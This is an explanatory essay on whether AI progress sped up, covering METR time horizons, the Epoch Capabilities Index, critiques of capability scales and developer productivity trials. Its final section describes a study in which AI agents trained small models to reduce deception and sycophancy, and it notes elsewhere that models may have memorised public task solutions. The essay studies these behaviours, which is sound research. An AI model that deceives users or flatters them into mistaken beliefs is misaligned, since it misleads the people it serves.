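*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, using 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours.

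METR first times people on the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. The original study drew on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Models then try the same tasks, currently six times each, and a program scores the results.

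Finally, METR fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of task length:

probability of success = sigmoid(slope × (log horizon − log task length))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into 50%, so the 50% horizon is the task length at which the bracket equals zero. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are about five times shorter than 50% horizons. A model with a one-hour 50% horizon should complete about 80% of 12-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and, because the curve is symmetrical, about 20% of five-hour tasks.

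A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

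The human completion times come from people who are new to the code. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to make repairs to METR's own software, so a task that takes a contractor eight hours could take a maintainer one.

### The shrinking doubling time

In March 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, but they had little more than a year of data to judge by.

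METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. It also calculated the doubling time from several starting dates.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
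| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

(The revised figure from 2019 reuses the original results for the three oldest models.) If growth were steadily exponential, the doubling time would be about the same whatever the starting date. On both sets of tasks, it is much shorter with a later start, as it would be if growth had sped up. However, the last row is based on the fewest models, and METR gives no margin of error for it.

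The two sets of tasks give different results, so the estimates are imprecise. The revision cut the horizon of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised that of GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The measured doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, mostly because of the change in tasks. The bend appears with both sets, but its steepness depends on which one METR uses.

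Measurements became less reliable as models approached the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) said that correcting a mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the post-2024 rate. In May, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on these tasks.

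METR therefore needed longer tasks, which it had by November. Using new tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models.

As a rough check, going from about 1 hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 takes log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. The old seven-month trend would have reached only about 7 hours, while doubling every 3.6 months would have reached 47 hours.

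This comparison is rough because the two horizons come from different tasks. The January revision changed GPT-5's horizon by a factor of 1.55. If the 27-hour figure were wrong by up to that factor in either direction, the doubling time would be between 3.7 and 4.9 months. For the seven-month trend to hold, the 27-hour figure would have to be almost four times the true value.

Shorter comparisons are much less reliable. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12, which implies a doubling every two months. Cotra had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she considered that forecast much too conservative. The rise from 12 hours in February to 27 in November, however, implies a doubling only about every eight months and makes the January forecast look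 nearly right. The pace of progress probably didn't change this much, since the 12-hour estimate was very uncertain and the tasks changed in between.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, no shorter than the 109 and 89 days METR had already found for models released since 2024. Time horizons therefore show no sign of a further speed-up during 2026, though the new tasks could obscure a modest one.

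### Errors in the human times

METR's method treats the time each task takes a human as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026) dropped this assumption in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons themselves changed more, rising by 28 to 47% when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3.

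The doubling time is steadier because many errors affect all models alike. If every human time were half what it should be, every horizon would be too, and the line on a logarithmic axis would be lower but just as steep. Only an error that varies with task length can change its slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by giving harder tasks to stronger people, though the available data can't test this. If so, the long tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR's figures suggest, and horizons would have grown faster than measured.

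A more specific reason to doubt the bend is METR's assumption that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using results from 26 models on the 228 tasks. They replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results left out of the fit better than METR's straight line.

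Leading models crossed this flat stretch almost exactly when the supposed bend occurred. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour in early 2025. Some of the rapid growth in 2024 may therefore have required little improvement in the models.

But under this explanation, growth should have slowed again once horizons passed 30 minutes, and it didn't. On METR's revised tasks, the best horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November. It doubled every 3.7 months, entirely above the flat stretch. The uneven scale could have made the speed-up look earlier or sharper than it was, but it can't explain the fast growth in 2025.

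### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

Time horizons need tasks that people have been able to do and somebody has timed. The ECI avoids this by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark from the models' own scores:

score = sigmoid(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The slope determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The formula is nearly the same as METR's, except that difficulty is estimated rather than set to the logarithm of the time a human takes.

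The table shows the predicted scores on two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.1.

| Capability | Score on the easy benchmark (difficulty 120) | Score on the hard benchmark (difficulty 150) |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 27% | 2% |
| 120 | 50% | 5% |
| 130 | 73% | 12% |
| 140 | 88% | 27% |
| 150 | 95% | 50% |
| 160 | 98% | 73% |

Epoch AI starts from the scores and finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that reproduce them most closely. A model doesn't need results on every benchmark. An old model may have results only on easy benchmarks and a new one only on hard benchmarks, but models from the years between have results on both, which makes it possible to place the old and new models on the same scale.

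The table also shows why a single benchmark is a poor test of acceleration. Capability rises by 10 points in every row, yet the score on the hard benchmark rises by 3 points, then 7, 15 and 23. Meanwhile, progress on the easy benchmark seems to be grinding to a halt. The ECI corrects for this distortion, provided that the formula describes real benchmarks well. (It doesn't follow that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.)

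### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI checked four measures for a change of pace: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, its own index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and another index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems for which models must write working code. It fitted eight curves to each measure.

| Curve | Formula, with *t* as time | Rate of progress |
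|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Different for each type of model |
| Line with an optional break | One line, or two with the best-fitting break | Changes once at most |
| Line with a logarithmic term | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount each year |
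| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Rises |
| Exponential | *a* + *be*^(*ct*) | Rises by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbola | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at *t*₀ |

Epoch AI first took the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so a straight line means that the time horizon grows exponentially. An exponential curve would mean that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

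A flexible curve can nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, if only by following the noise. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves on data they hadn't been fitted to. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far off its predictions were for later models. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated the test. The main criterion, chosen in advance, was the average error over the following six months.

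Epoch AI also repeated the analysis on four versions of the data and reached broadly the same conclusions. One version used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another drew a line between successive record scores, so that companies couldn't make progress look faster just by releasing models more often.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and across those three, separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. That is somewhat more than the 90% speed-up Epoch AI found earlier for the best ECI scores, but the earlier analysis looked for a date when the trend changed and didn't separate the two types of model.

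The reasoning split has an unfair advantage over the other curves, since nobody fitting a trend in June 2024 would have known to give reasoning models a separate line. The finding of acceleration doesn't depend on this split, because several of the curves with a rising rate also predicted well on each measure. However, the results don't settle whether the pace rose once or was still rising. The study also can't show that reasoning training was the cause, because over the same few months developers also increased reinforcement learning and let models use more computing power to answer each question.

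### Why the speed-up may be narrower than it looks

WeirdML was the exception, in that a single straight line predicted its scores best, with no sign of a change when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI suggests the reason is that WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. If that is right, the acceleration doesn't extend even to all programming. But the WeirdML data begin only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real change.

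The three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked and companies have concentrated reinforcement learning. It is much harder to reward a model for choosing a good research direction, because nobody will know for a year whether the choice was good. The three measures also cover many of the same models and skills, so they are not independent evidence of acceleration.

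Evidence from less tidy work is mixed. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. That result dates from March 2025, when reasoning models were only six months old. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons were at very different levels. It also found that models do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it.

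METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers didn't consider any of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These results show that models are still weak at such work, but they could still be improving quickly. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are getting better at tasks that are hard to score. Nobody has yet shown that this improvement sped up in 2024. Showing that would require results from older models on the same tasks.

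### The sigmoid that levelled off too soon

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) drew the opposite conclusion from METR's data. Their preprint *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, dated 9 February, fits a sigmoid to the time horizons of 15 leading models and puts its inflection point at 6 June 2025, which would mean growth had been slowing for eight months when the preprint appeared. They presented this as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not a firm forecast.

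The curve has a ceiling, and its height follows from the inflection point. The formula is

horizon = ceiling × sigmoid(*a* × date + *b*)

A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the ceiling is twice the fitted horizon on that date. METR's original estimates were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. The fitted curve misses the data by about 5 minutes on average (the mean squared error is 27), so it must have passed through roughly 100 minutes in early June. That implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes, or 3 hours and 20 minutes.

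METR had already published a longer time horizon in December 2025, an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models. That estimate's margin of error included the ceiling. But on 20 February, eleven days after the date on the preprint, METR added Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and even the low end of its range, 5.3 hours, was well above the ceiling. The November figure of 27 hours is about eight times the ceiling.

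The fit went wrong partly because of how it measured errors. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, whereas METR fits its trend to the logarithms of the horizons. A 10% error on a 173-minute horizon adds about 300 to the total squared error, while a 100% error on GPT-4's original 5.4 minutes adds only 29. The curve therefore depended almost entirely on the latest few models. Their horizons happened to rise by similar numbers of minutes from one model to the next, forming a straight stretch that closely fits the middle of a sigmoid.

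Ge and colleagues' curve has a smaller error than METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because the two methods minimise different quantities and neither was tested on later data. METR objects to sigmoid fits more generally, because early data barely constrain where the curve will level off.

### Stacked S-curves

The preprint also contains a better idea, which survives the failure of the simple sigmoid. Ge and colleagues treat a model's horizon as the product of two abilities:

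horizon = constant × base × (1 + weight × reasoning)

Base ability comes from pretraining and other ordinary training, and reasoning ability comes from newer methods. Each follows its own S-curve. In the fitted curves, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared, and reasoning ability was due to reach its inflection point in June 2026. Overall progress looked exponential because reasoning became the main source of growth as base ability levelled off.

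This version's forecast was also too low. It stayed close to METR's seven-month doubling trend until July 2026 and then flattened. Starting from one hour in March 2025, that trend gives about five hours by July 2026, and Opus 4.6 had probably passed that in February 2026. This error doesn't rule out reasoning levelling off later.

An example shows how S-curves can add up to exponential growth. Suppose each new method doubles capability once in its first year, twice in its second, once in its third and then never again. Suppose also that researchers find one such method in each of the first five years and none afterwards.

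| Year | New method | Doublings that year | Capability at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 (A) | 2 |
| 2 | B | 3 (A 2, B 1) | 16 |
| 3 | C | 4 (A 1, B 2, C 1) | 256 |
| 4 | D | 4 (B 1, C 2, D 1) | 4,096 |
| 5 | E | 4 (C 1, D 2, E 1) | 65,536 |
| 6 | none | 3 (D 1, E 2) | 524,288 |
| 7 | none | 1 (E 1) | 1,048,576 |
| 8 | none | 0 | 1,048,576 |

From year 3 to year 5, capability grows exactly 16-fold a year, although every method follows an S-curve and method A has already stopped improving. Nothing in the record up to year 5 indicates that growth is about to stop. In year 6 capability still grows eightfold, which could be mistaken for an ordinary bad year.

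Ge and colleagues prove a related result for a product of *k* sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. At first the product grows like *e*^(*kx*), where *x* is time. Growth then slows as each sigmoid levels off, and stops after the last one does. On a logarithmic axis the product can only bend downward, because each sigmoid does, so it can't produce a speed-up like the one in 2024. The two-part model can produce one because the "1 +" in its formula lets reasoning contribute almost nothing at first and then multiply everything else.

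Ge and colleagues largely agree with Epoch AI that reasoning models caused the 2024 bend, but the two differ over what to expect next. Extending Epoch AI's steeper line assumes that reasoning training will keep producing gains, or that something will replace it in time. The growth in horizons up to November 2026 fits either possibility. Outside researchers can't easily tell which is right because, as Ge and colleagues point out, companies reveal too little about their best models for anyone to separate the contributions of data, network design and training methods. Another S-curve may already have begun inside a laboratory without outsiders being able to identify it.

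## Whether a capability scale can show acceleration

The ECI and METR's time horizon both rose faster after 2024, but this doesn't necessarily mean that AI itself improved faster. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that claims about the speed of progress need a scale on which every step means the same amount of improvement, and that no measure of AI has such a scale.

### Order, intervals and ratios

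Finishing positions in a race form an ordinal scale. They show who was faster but not by how much, since the gap between first and second could be a hundredth of a second or a minute. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, because a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as a rise from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero on this scale is only the freezing point of water. Lengths, durations and sums of money have a true zero and form ratio scales, so 20 metres is twice as long as 10.

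Ranking two models requires only an ordinal scale. Saying that AI improved more this year than last requires an interval scale, and saying that its capability grows by 50% a year requires a ratio scale.

Exam marks are a ratio scale for counting correct answers, but as Lewis points out, someone who gets six questions right out of ten isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets four. Sprinting ability is easier to measure, because a 100-metre time is almost exactly what people mean by "fast". Footballing ability is more typical. The best players win far more than ordinary professionals but don't run ten times as fast, and there is no agreed scale for how much better they are.

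An invented example shows how much the choice of scale matters. A company releases one model a year, and testers measure each model in three ways.

| Model | Index | Length of task it can do | Test questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 hour | 50% |
| B | 20 | 2 hours | 75% |
| C | 30 | 4 hours | 88% |
| D | 40 | 8 hours | 94% |
| E | 50 | 16 hours | 97% |

All three columns rank the models in the same order, and every number could be correct. But on a graph, the index is a straight line, task length curves steeply upward, and the test score flattens out. Plotting task length on a logarithmic axis would straighten its curve, but that assumes every doubling is an equal step in ability.

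Measurements of real models conflict just as much. An early version of the ECI put the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at possibly twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The later gap was about 30 times as large as the earlier one when measured in minutes of time horizon, according to Lewis. Yet many people were less impressed by the later gap.

### The ceiling on MMLU

Yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to genetics, fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 because scores were nearing the test's maximum. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) mistakes this for a slowdown in progress. Because annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion over the same period, El Louadi concludes that returns are diminishing.

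But GPT-4 had already scored 86.4% by 2023. Even a perfect score the next year would have been a gain of only 13.6 points, less than the gain in 2021. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) puts the practical ceiling at about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Lee's scores can be used to compare two ways of measuring progress.

| Year | Model | Score | Points gained per year | Points left below 93% | Yearly fall in points left |
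|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9% | | 49.1 | |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% | 14.2 | 6.6 | 49% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 88.7% | 2.3 | 4.3 | 35% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 1.5 | 2.8 | 35% |

Measured in points, progress slowed to about a tenth of its earlier rate. As a share of the distance left to the ceiling, annual progress fell from 49% to 35% and then held steady. This second measure doesn't give the true rate either, because it depends on exactly where the ceiling is, and Lee warns that differences among scores this high could be noise.

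By contrast, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test released in early 2025, rose from 13.4% to 44.7% by April 2026. This isn't evidence of acceleration, because even if models improve steadily, scores on a hard test rise faster once models can answer more than a few questions.

### How the ECI gets its intervals

The ECI avoids the ceiling of any single test by combining many of them, but the formula that combines them also determines how large each gain in capability appears. It converts scores into capability using a curve called the link function. With the S-shaped logistic curve that Epoch AI uses, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as about the same gain as going from 88% to 95%. With a straight line, it would count as more than three times as much. The data don't establish which is right. Lewis notes that a straight line cut off at the top and bottom fits the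 scores about as well as the logistic curve, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864.

Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because the broad picture hardly depends on the curve. Even replacing each model's ECI with its rank, which discards the sizes of the gaps between models, gives numbers that correlate at about 0.97 with the originals. But a correlation that high doesn't show that the scale is reliable for detecting acceleration, because a line whose slope doubles halfway along has a correlation of 0.99 with a straight one.

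A more serious problem is that the ECI assumes every benchmark follows the same curve, only shifted or stretched. There is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should share a curve. If each benchmark could have its own shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models, and any rescaling that kept that order would fit equally well. According to Lewis, Epoch AI accepts that other things people care about may not rise in step with the ECI, but still treats a change in the ECI's trend as a change in the pace of progress.

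Benchmarks also change as models improve, because their designers choose tasks that current models can almost do. In principle, this could hide a slowdown. If AI were improving more and more slowly while new benchmarks measured ever smaller differences, scores could keep rising at the same rate.

A change in the mix of benchmarks could also create an apparent speed-up. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onward, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, as developers began releasing models trained for those tasks. Lewis found that scores on these benchmarks respond about 1.5 times as sharply to differences in capability as scores on older ones. The ECI may therefore have bent upward partly because the tests moved towards what reasoning models do best. WeirdML, whose scores respond less sharply, showed no bend, as we would expect if this explanation were right.

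Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The ECI's formula gives each benchmark its own slope, so it may have corrected for the sharper tests, and the same pattern could appear if AI really had sped up. As a check, a reader suggested recalculating the index using only benchmarks older than the models they score. Lewis guessed that the speed-up would survive and shrink only a little. If it disappeared, that wouldn't settle much, because with about 50 benchmarks, about 200 models and many missing results, leaving out data could easily hide a real change.

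### A join in METR's tasks

Time horizons have a true zero and a natural unit, but they are a ratio scale for task length, not for capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If minutes measured capability, this one update would have improved AI more than all previous progress combined. In doublings, the update was a much smaller step, adding 1.3 to the roughly 13 between GPT-2's two seconds and Opus 4.5.

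Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in horizons comes from people rather than AI. The time a person needs may grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them, in which case AI ability would be growing steadily. That is a good reason to count in doublings, as METR's trend does, but it doesn't explain why the doublings started coming faster.

Lewis points to the way METR built its set of tasks. Roughly the easiest quarter are single-step software tasks that take people seconds, and most of the rest come from HCAST, a collection of longer tasks. Scores started to rise faster at about the point when models had mastered the short tasks and moved on to HCAST.

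A model has to get many steps right to finish a long task. If its success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its score on single-step tasks goes up by 5 points, but its score on 20-step tasks goes from 12% to 36%. Once models reached the longer tasks, steady improvement would look faster from then on. If so, the ECI and time horizons don't confirm each other, because both may show acceleration only because tests of long chains of reasoning became dominant as reasoning models arrived.

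The join distorts some results. If Opus 4.6 had passed all the short tasks it failed, its horizon would have been about 25% *shorter*. METR fits one curve to all the tasks, and the extra successes would make that curve steeper, so it would drop below 50% at a shorter task length.

It is less clear that the join caused the bend, because METR's scale uses human working time rather than the raw score. Any distortion would last only if each doubling of human time added less difficulty for AI among long tasks than among short ones. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. If the slope is similar on both sides of the flat stretch, any distortion was temporary.

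### Criticisms of METR's tasks and timings

Witkin goes much further than Lewis in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that METR's results support no meaningful conclusion. One complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic because they are scored automatically, nothing changes unless the model changes it, a single mistake rarely ruins the work, and the model has nobody to cooperate or compete with. In the original study, no model completed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks.

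METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work, but found that models improved at a similar rate on the messier ones. In a January 2026 note (METR, 2026), one of the study's main authors adds that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight. The same author acknowledges that companies can train models on any task that a program can grade, which makes it hard to build such tasks without overestimating real-world performance. This kind of training expanded with the first reasoning models, so horizon growth could have sped up more in 2024 than progress on useful work did.

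Witkin also points out that about a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have memorised. Memorising would inflate the horizons, but it would produce a bend only if models had started memorising more around 2024.

The human times are another weakness. METR had about three successful attempts per HCAST task, mostly by people its staff knew professionally. It paid them by the hour, with bonuses for success and speed, but Witkin argues that this still rewarded most of them for working slowly. Defenders of the chart reply that inflated times wouldn't change its slope. Witkin answers that specialists might save far more time on long tasks than on short ones, in which case horizons grew more slowly than METR found.

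When METR watched recordings of people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, many spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This inflates the measured length of short tasks the most, so correcting for it would make growth look faster, not slower.

METR argues in a note that errors of this kind barely affect the long-run trend, because task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the longest tasks were overstated fourfold relative to the shortest, the true span would be 11.3 doublings, and a doubling time of 7 months would become 8.2 months.

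The 2025 speed-up is much more sensitive to errors in task length. If METR had overstated the length of five-hour tasks only twofold relative to one-hour tasks, the rise from one hour to five between February and November would have been 1.3 doublings rather than 2.3, or one every 6.8 months, which is almost no speed-up. METR's Tom Cunningham raised this concern because most of the long tasks have only estimated times. The 27-hour horizon of November 2026 is much harder to reconcile with the old trend, since that would take an error of more than threefold.

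Witkin expected METR's margins of error to be enormous if they included its uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. When ErnestScribbler included that uncertainty, the margins widened by 14%. The wider margins account for chance differences between people, but not for a bias in who took part.

The shortage of long tasks is harder to fix. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers could take a month off for it.

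### What different units leave standing

Like the order of the models, a sudden change of pace can survive a change of units, and this is where Lewis's general argument is weakest. Suppose capability rises by 1 unit a month until April 2024 and by 2 a month afterwards. On another scale, where each unit is 1% longer than the one before, the pace would also almost exactly double that April. Only a scale whose units change abruptly at the same point could create or hide such a change of pace. The join in METR's tasks and the new benchmarks of 2024 are therefore serious objections, while the general lack of natural units is not.

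A gradual change of pace can come from the choice of scale. Stretching the scale smoothly can turn a straight line into a hyperbola, so the units matter much more to whether AI progress is *still* accelerating than to whether it sped up in 2024.

Readers of Lewis's essay raised other objections. One argued that the nearly straight ECI trend and the exponential growth in time horizon show the same progress in different units, which Lewis had also said. Another pointed out that even temperature had no obvious scale at first, and that scientists generally choose measures by how well they predict the outcomes they care about. By that standard, a capability scale is useful if trends on it predict later results, whether or not its units are equal.

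Testing a forecast made in advance doesn't require equal units either. Under METR's original trend, models would be able to complete month-long tasks (167 working hours) half the time by 2030. From 27 hours in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months would bring them to that length around September 2027. That would beat the forecast on any scale that ranks the models in the same order. It would refute the old trend but wouldn't show how much more capable the models had become.

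Changing an assumption can also move the estimated date of a milestone much less than it moves a model's estimated capability. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares models with people, who also fail some of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon drops from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes if people with better incentives would do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks. The estimated date at which AI matches people moves only from early to late 2026.

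Hours of work and sums of money have a practical meaning that an index lacks. The hours should come from real work, though, and Naam finds much shorter horizons in companies' own data than in extrapolations from METR's tests. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option, because what customers will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them. But money doesn't track difficulty for AI very well. When OpenAI tested models on paid programming jobs, a job's price didn't predict whether the models would succeed at it. Revenue also can't follow its current trend for long. One of Lewis's readers calculated that, if the trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output within about three years.

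## Experiments on whether AI speeds up research and programming

If AI is speeding up its own development, it must be helping the people who build it work faster or doing some of their work. Researchers can test this by timing the same kind of work with and without AI. They measure the result in hours, so they don't have to choose a scale for AI capability.

### METR's developer trials

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed 246 tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, so differences in skill between programmers couldn't explain the result. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Yet the programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026).

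The tools behind that result are long out of date, from when the best model's time horizon was about an hour. In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and it published the results in February (METR, 2026).

| Trial | Developers | Pay per hour | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
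| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taking 18% less time means working about 1.2 times as fast. Both later intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no speed-up. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) objects to posts that present the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost, because METR considers the data too compromised to give a reliable figure.

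The experiment ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and the lower pay probably made it easier to refuse. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Holding back even one such task can greatly distort the result. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9 hours with AI, plus one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 83, a saving of 25%. If the developer leaves out the last task, the trial measures a saving of only 10%.

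METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger than the measured one, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much larger. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), however, describes the same data as a sign of "material acceleration".

One re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to allow for the people and tasks missing from the trial. It estimated a speed-up of 12% on tasks where developers expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. With assumptions chosen to favour AI, the overall speed-up rose to 20%. But this estimate builds on the effects seen in the trial, so it could still miss tasks like the one that shrinks from 20 hours to 2.

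A different study design would create other problems. If METR assigned each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, developers could no longer withhold particular tasks from the study, but those keenest on AI would be even less willing to join. METR is also considering giving everyone the same fixed tasks, but then it would no longer be studying people's own work.

### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

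Developers who use AI never see how long the same task would have taken without it. Some told METR that they worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to say how many hours a task had taken. Others said they now chose tasks that suited AI, or that the quality of the finished work differed.

The developers in early 2025 thought they were working at 1.2 times their normal speed but were working at 0.84 times (1/1.19), so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. Anthropic's staff reported a 50% productivity boost in late 2025, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. There is no particular reason to expect the same error from different people using better tools, but an error of that size would mean they sincerely reported a 50% gain when the real gain was about 5%.

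### AI agents that search for better training methods

AI can also do research without a person operating it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified.

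The agents succeeded on all ten problems, and their top-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on benchmarks that the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety supplied 30 ideas, covering seven of the problems. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

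The comparison favored the agents, which could spend their time testing and revising ideas, while the researchers had only up to eight hours to develop an idea and no chance to test and revise it. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. The AI result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and differed only through noise in the scoring, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The agents' gains on unseen benchmarks show that their improvement wasn't all noise, but their lead over people is probably exaggerated. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison either.

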